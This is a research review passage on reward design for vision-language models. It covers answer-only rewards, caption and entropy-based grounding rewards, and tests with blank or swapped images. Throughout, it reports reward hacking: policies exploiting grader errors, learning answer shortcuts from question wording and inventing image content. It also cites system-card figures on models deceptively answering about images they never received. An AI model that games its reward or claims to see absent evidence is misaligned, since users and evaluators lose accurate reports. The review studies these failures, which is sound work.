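It is plausible that rewarding visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable, but the experiment supports this conclusion only weakly, because the task changed along with the check. The keyword check ran on the safety task and the VLM check on charts, where hacking was much rarer to begin with. The same VLM also supplied the reward and graded the results. VLM judges can accept a false claim even when they read the image correctly, and a policy that had learned to exploit such errors would still have received good grades. Running both checks on the same task, with a different model or people as graders, would be a fairer test.

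### Rewards for the final answer alone

Developers can avoid judging descriptions by training on questions with known answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the policy's final answer with the correct one and ignores the reasoning, except perhaps its format. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a reward does not indicate which parts of the image justify an answer. A policy that invents a detail and then guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reaches the answer by reading the image.

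*Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that another team had trained by this method, one on text-only medical questions and one on PMC-VQA, a dataset of questions about medical images. Each model answered 400 medical questions with the right image, with a plain grey image and with the image from another question.

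In 38 to 43 per cent of responses, the models claimed to see something in the image but gave the same answer when they received a different image. Zafar and colleagues call this hallucinated visual reasoning, but an unchanged answer does not prove hallucination, because it may be correct for both images. If the question is whether the liver in a scan looks normal, and both the original and the substituted scan show a normal liver, the test would count a model that reads both correctly as hallucinating.

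The evidence against the reward would be stronger if the model's response to a swapped image changed after training. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer in 48.2 per cent of cases when the image was swapped. After training on PMC-VQA, it did so in 39.8 per cent of cases, although its accuracy rose from 56.5 to 58.8 per cent. After text-only training, it changed its answer in 50.0 per cent of cases.

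About half of that 8.4-point fall is harmless. The published rates imply that 4.1 points come from switching less often between two wrong answers. Another 3.6 points come from cases where the model answered correctly with the right image and incorrectly with the other one. This is a real loss, because the image helped in those cases. The remaining 0.7 points come from cases where the right image had misled the model.

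The results on PMC-VQA itself are more worrying:

| Image | Before training | After training on PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right image | 50% | 57% |
| Grey image | 29% | 48% |
| Image from another question | 25% | 44% |

Accuracy rose by 7 points with the right image but by 19 points without it. The model had apparently learned patterns in the questions and answer options that made the image less necessary, much like the text-only shortcuts that reward models learn. The test used only 100 questions from each dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

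### Training with the images removed

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the policy needs the images during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems with GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or with the diagram from another problem. In others they kept the diagram and removed the problem text. The table shows average accuracy on four visual maths benchmarks, where all models received the normal images.

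| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Images from other problems | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training with blank images produced half the normal gain for the 3B model and 86 per cent of it for the 7B model. After training with mismatched diagrams, the 7B model scored 0.7 points higher than after normal training, though this difference could be chance.

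The policy could still learn because it got a few answers right, either by luck or because the text alone was enough. Before training, the 3B model solved 7.6 per cent of the geometry problems with blank images and the 7B model 9.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these answers contained sound reasoning around an invented diagram, and that rewarding them strengthened the reasoning. They got similar results by training on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple rendered objects, but again tested the models on maths. Better reasoning raises scores on these benchmarks even if the model reads images no better than before. In the grey-canvas experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, training also helped on geometry but not on the other task.

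When the diagram is blank, the policy should say so, but that response never earns a reward, while inventing a diagram occasionally does. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their models became less likely to say that an image was missing.

### Does answer-only training harm perception?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models trained for reasoning with the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from. All eight did worse on a set of five perception and hallucination benchmarks. Models first trained on written examples of reasoning generally did worse than those trained by reinforcement learning alone. On 500 perception questions, four 7B models trained by reinforcement learning alone scored between 60.3 and 63.3 per cent, while the two with both kinds of training scored 55.7 and 59.2. The pattern was less clear among 3B models. Different teams trained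 the models on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, offer a closer comparison, because they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves.

| Model | MathVista (maths) | MMBench (general) | POPE | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 46.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 43.5 |
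| GRPO | 69.3 | 86.8 | 83.6 | 42.3 |

GRPO raised the maths score by 5.6 points and the general score slightly. Resistance to hallucination fell by 4.2 points on VideoHallucer, a video test, and by 0.8 points on POPE, a drop that may be too small to be meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues' models show no such decline in a different test, which replaced the benchmark images with blank ones. If normal training had made the models rely less on images, this change should have lowered their accuracy less.

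| Model | With images | With blank images | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 39.7% | 23.8% | 40% |
| 3B, after training | 44.7% | 26.1% | 42% |
| 7B, before training | 50.9% | 29.2% | 43% |
| 7B, after training | 53.5% | 30.7% | 43% |

The share lost hardly changed. This comparison suggests that the models improved at reasoning and depended on the image about as much as before. It does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training makes models rely more on text.

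Some of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. A maths problem needs both perception and reasoning, so better reasoning can hide a small loss of perception. The loss becomes visible on questions that need little reasoning, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Testing with blank images also cannot reveal subtle misreadings, since a model may depend on the diagram and still misread an angle.

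The training questions also differ. After training on PMC-VQA, a model could answer nearly half of the questions about medical images without seeing the images, so a policy could ignore them and still earn much of the reward. In the geometry set, fewer than one in ten answers were right without the diagram, so a policy that ignored the diagrams would have missed most of the reward.

Liu and colleagues found that as models' reasoning grew longer, they paid less attention to the image and relied more on the wording of the question. Accuracy on perception tasks usually rose with moderate reasoning and then fell, and the best length was shorter than for maths. Training that encourages long reasoning could therefore increase hallucination even if the model's vision has not changed. If so, limiting reasoning length for simple perception questions should recover some of the lost accuracy.

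These results show that a rising score on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence of better perception. They do not show that answer-only training generally damages vision, but they do show that the risk is greatest when the wording of the training questions gives away the answers.

### A reward for captions that contain the answer

Pan and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding the description as well as the answer. Their policy first plans where to look, then writes a caption of the relevant parts of the image, reasons about it and answers. A separate language model receives the caption and the question but not the image. If that model answers correctly, the policy earns an extra reward.

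They also trained only on questions the policy sometimes, but not always, got right, and added a loss term meant to stop training on one question from interfering with others. The table shows the results of keeping these two changes while removing parts of the caption method.

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|
| No caption | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| Caption without its own reward | 86.6 | 48.6 |
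| Caption with reward | 88.7 | 50.8 |

Rewarding the caption added about 2 points on each benchmark, more than writing a caption did by itself. The full method scored 5.1 points higher than plain GRPO on POPE and 8.5 points higher on VideoHallucer, so the other two changes account for part of the improvement.

The caption reward also has weaknesses. If the language model can answer from the question alone, any caption earns the reward. A policy could also solve the question itself and write the answer into the caption. Comparing the language model's accuracy with and without the caption would correct the first problem but not the second.

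The reward also doesn't penalise false details that have no bearing on the question. If somebody asks what colour the park bench is, the caption "a green bench with the park's name inscribed on it" leads to the right answer and earns full reward, even though the inscription is invented. The method needs questions with known answers, so it can't score responses to an open request to describe a photograph.

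A developer can make good perception a condition for the rest of the training instead of rewarding it with a bonus. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train the model's reasoning on a question only after it passes a perception check. Their method improved on GRPO by 6.6 per cent on MathVerse, a maths benchmark. The condition prevents the model from making up for a misread image by earning reward elsewhere, though the model can still exploit errors in the check.

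### VES-RFT: a reward for being influenced by the image

Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reward the effect of the image on the model's certainty. They run the model with and without the image and compare the entropy of its decision, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all options are equally likely. In simplified form,

evidence sensitivity = entropy without the image − entropy with the image

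Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph contains a chair. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 without the image and 0.95 with it. The entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.29 bits, so the evidence sensitivity is 0.59. A model that answered "yes" from habit, with a probability of 0.95 with or without the image, would score 0.

The measure does not depend on whether the model is right. If the image lowered the probability of "yes" to 0.05, the entropy would fall by the same amount, even if there was a chair. Hou and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. For yes/no questions it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a caption, the supplementary materials for *VES-RFT* give

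correctness = 1 − share of mentioned objects that are invented − (1 if any object is invented, otherwise 0)

with negative results set to 0. In practice this is all or nothing. A caption with one invented object gets 0, as does one with ten, and a caption that names a single real object gets the full point. This part of the reward therefore favours saying little.

On COCO photographs, training lowered the share of LLaVA 7B's captions that included an invented object by 12.8 percentage points. It also lowered the share of invented objects among all objects mentioned by 1.8 points. The next table gives accuracy on POPE, including a version with blurred and partly covered images.

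| Model | Original images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with VES-RFT | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VES-RFT | 88.9% | 77.4% |

Both models improved, and they kept most or all of the gain on degraded images. The published F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are harder to trust, because an accuracy of 84.8 per cent implies an F1 score of at least 82 when half of the correct answers are "yes", but the supplement lists 70.9.

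The comparison with the original models also does not separate the effect of evidence sensitivity from that of the correctness reward, which alone might have produced much of the gain. Hou and colleagues use the same correctness check in training and evaluation, and describe this as a protection against reward hacking. However, it makes reward hacking harder to detect in the evaluation, because a policy that exploited a gap in the check would score well in both. The check covers only 80 kinds of object, so an invented colour or inscription would pass.

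### Confident answers about missing images

A simple test of grounding is to ask a model about an image without providing one. The model passes if it says that it received no image, which does not require good vision.

*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which all images were removed from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI linked such behaviour to training, writing that models may learn to be overly confident about uncertain answers to earn a high reward.

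Rewarding correct final answers encourages a policy to guess rather than admit it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an admission both earn 0, guessing never lowers the reward. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing earns more than admitting, on average, only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the policy should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

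The improvement did not last in later versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessor on questions with missing images. It reports the share of each model's responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Questions | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

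OpenAI found that the increase came partly from prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even though they left no room to say that the image was missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient, so the instructions cannot explain the whole increase. OpenAI does not say in the card whether a change in rewards was responsible.

Over the same period, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent. A general measure of honesty can therefore improve while a model becomes more likely to describe an image it never received. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes estimates of deceptive behaviour on representative traffic, but its text gives no result for missing images, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI reversed the increase.
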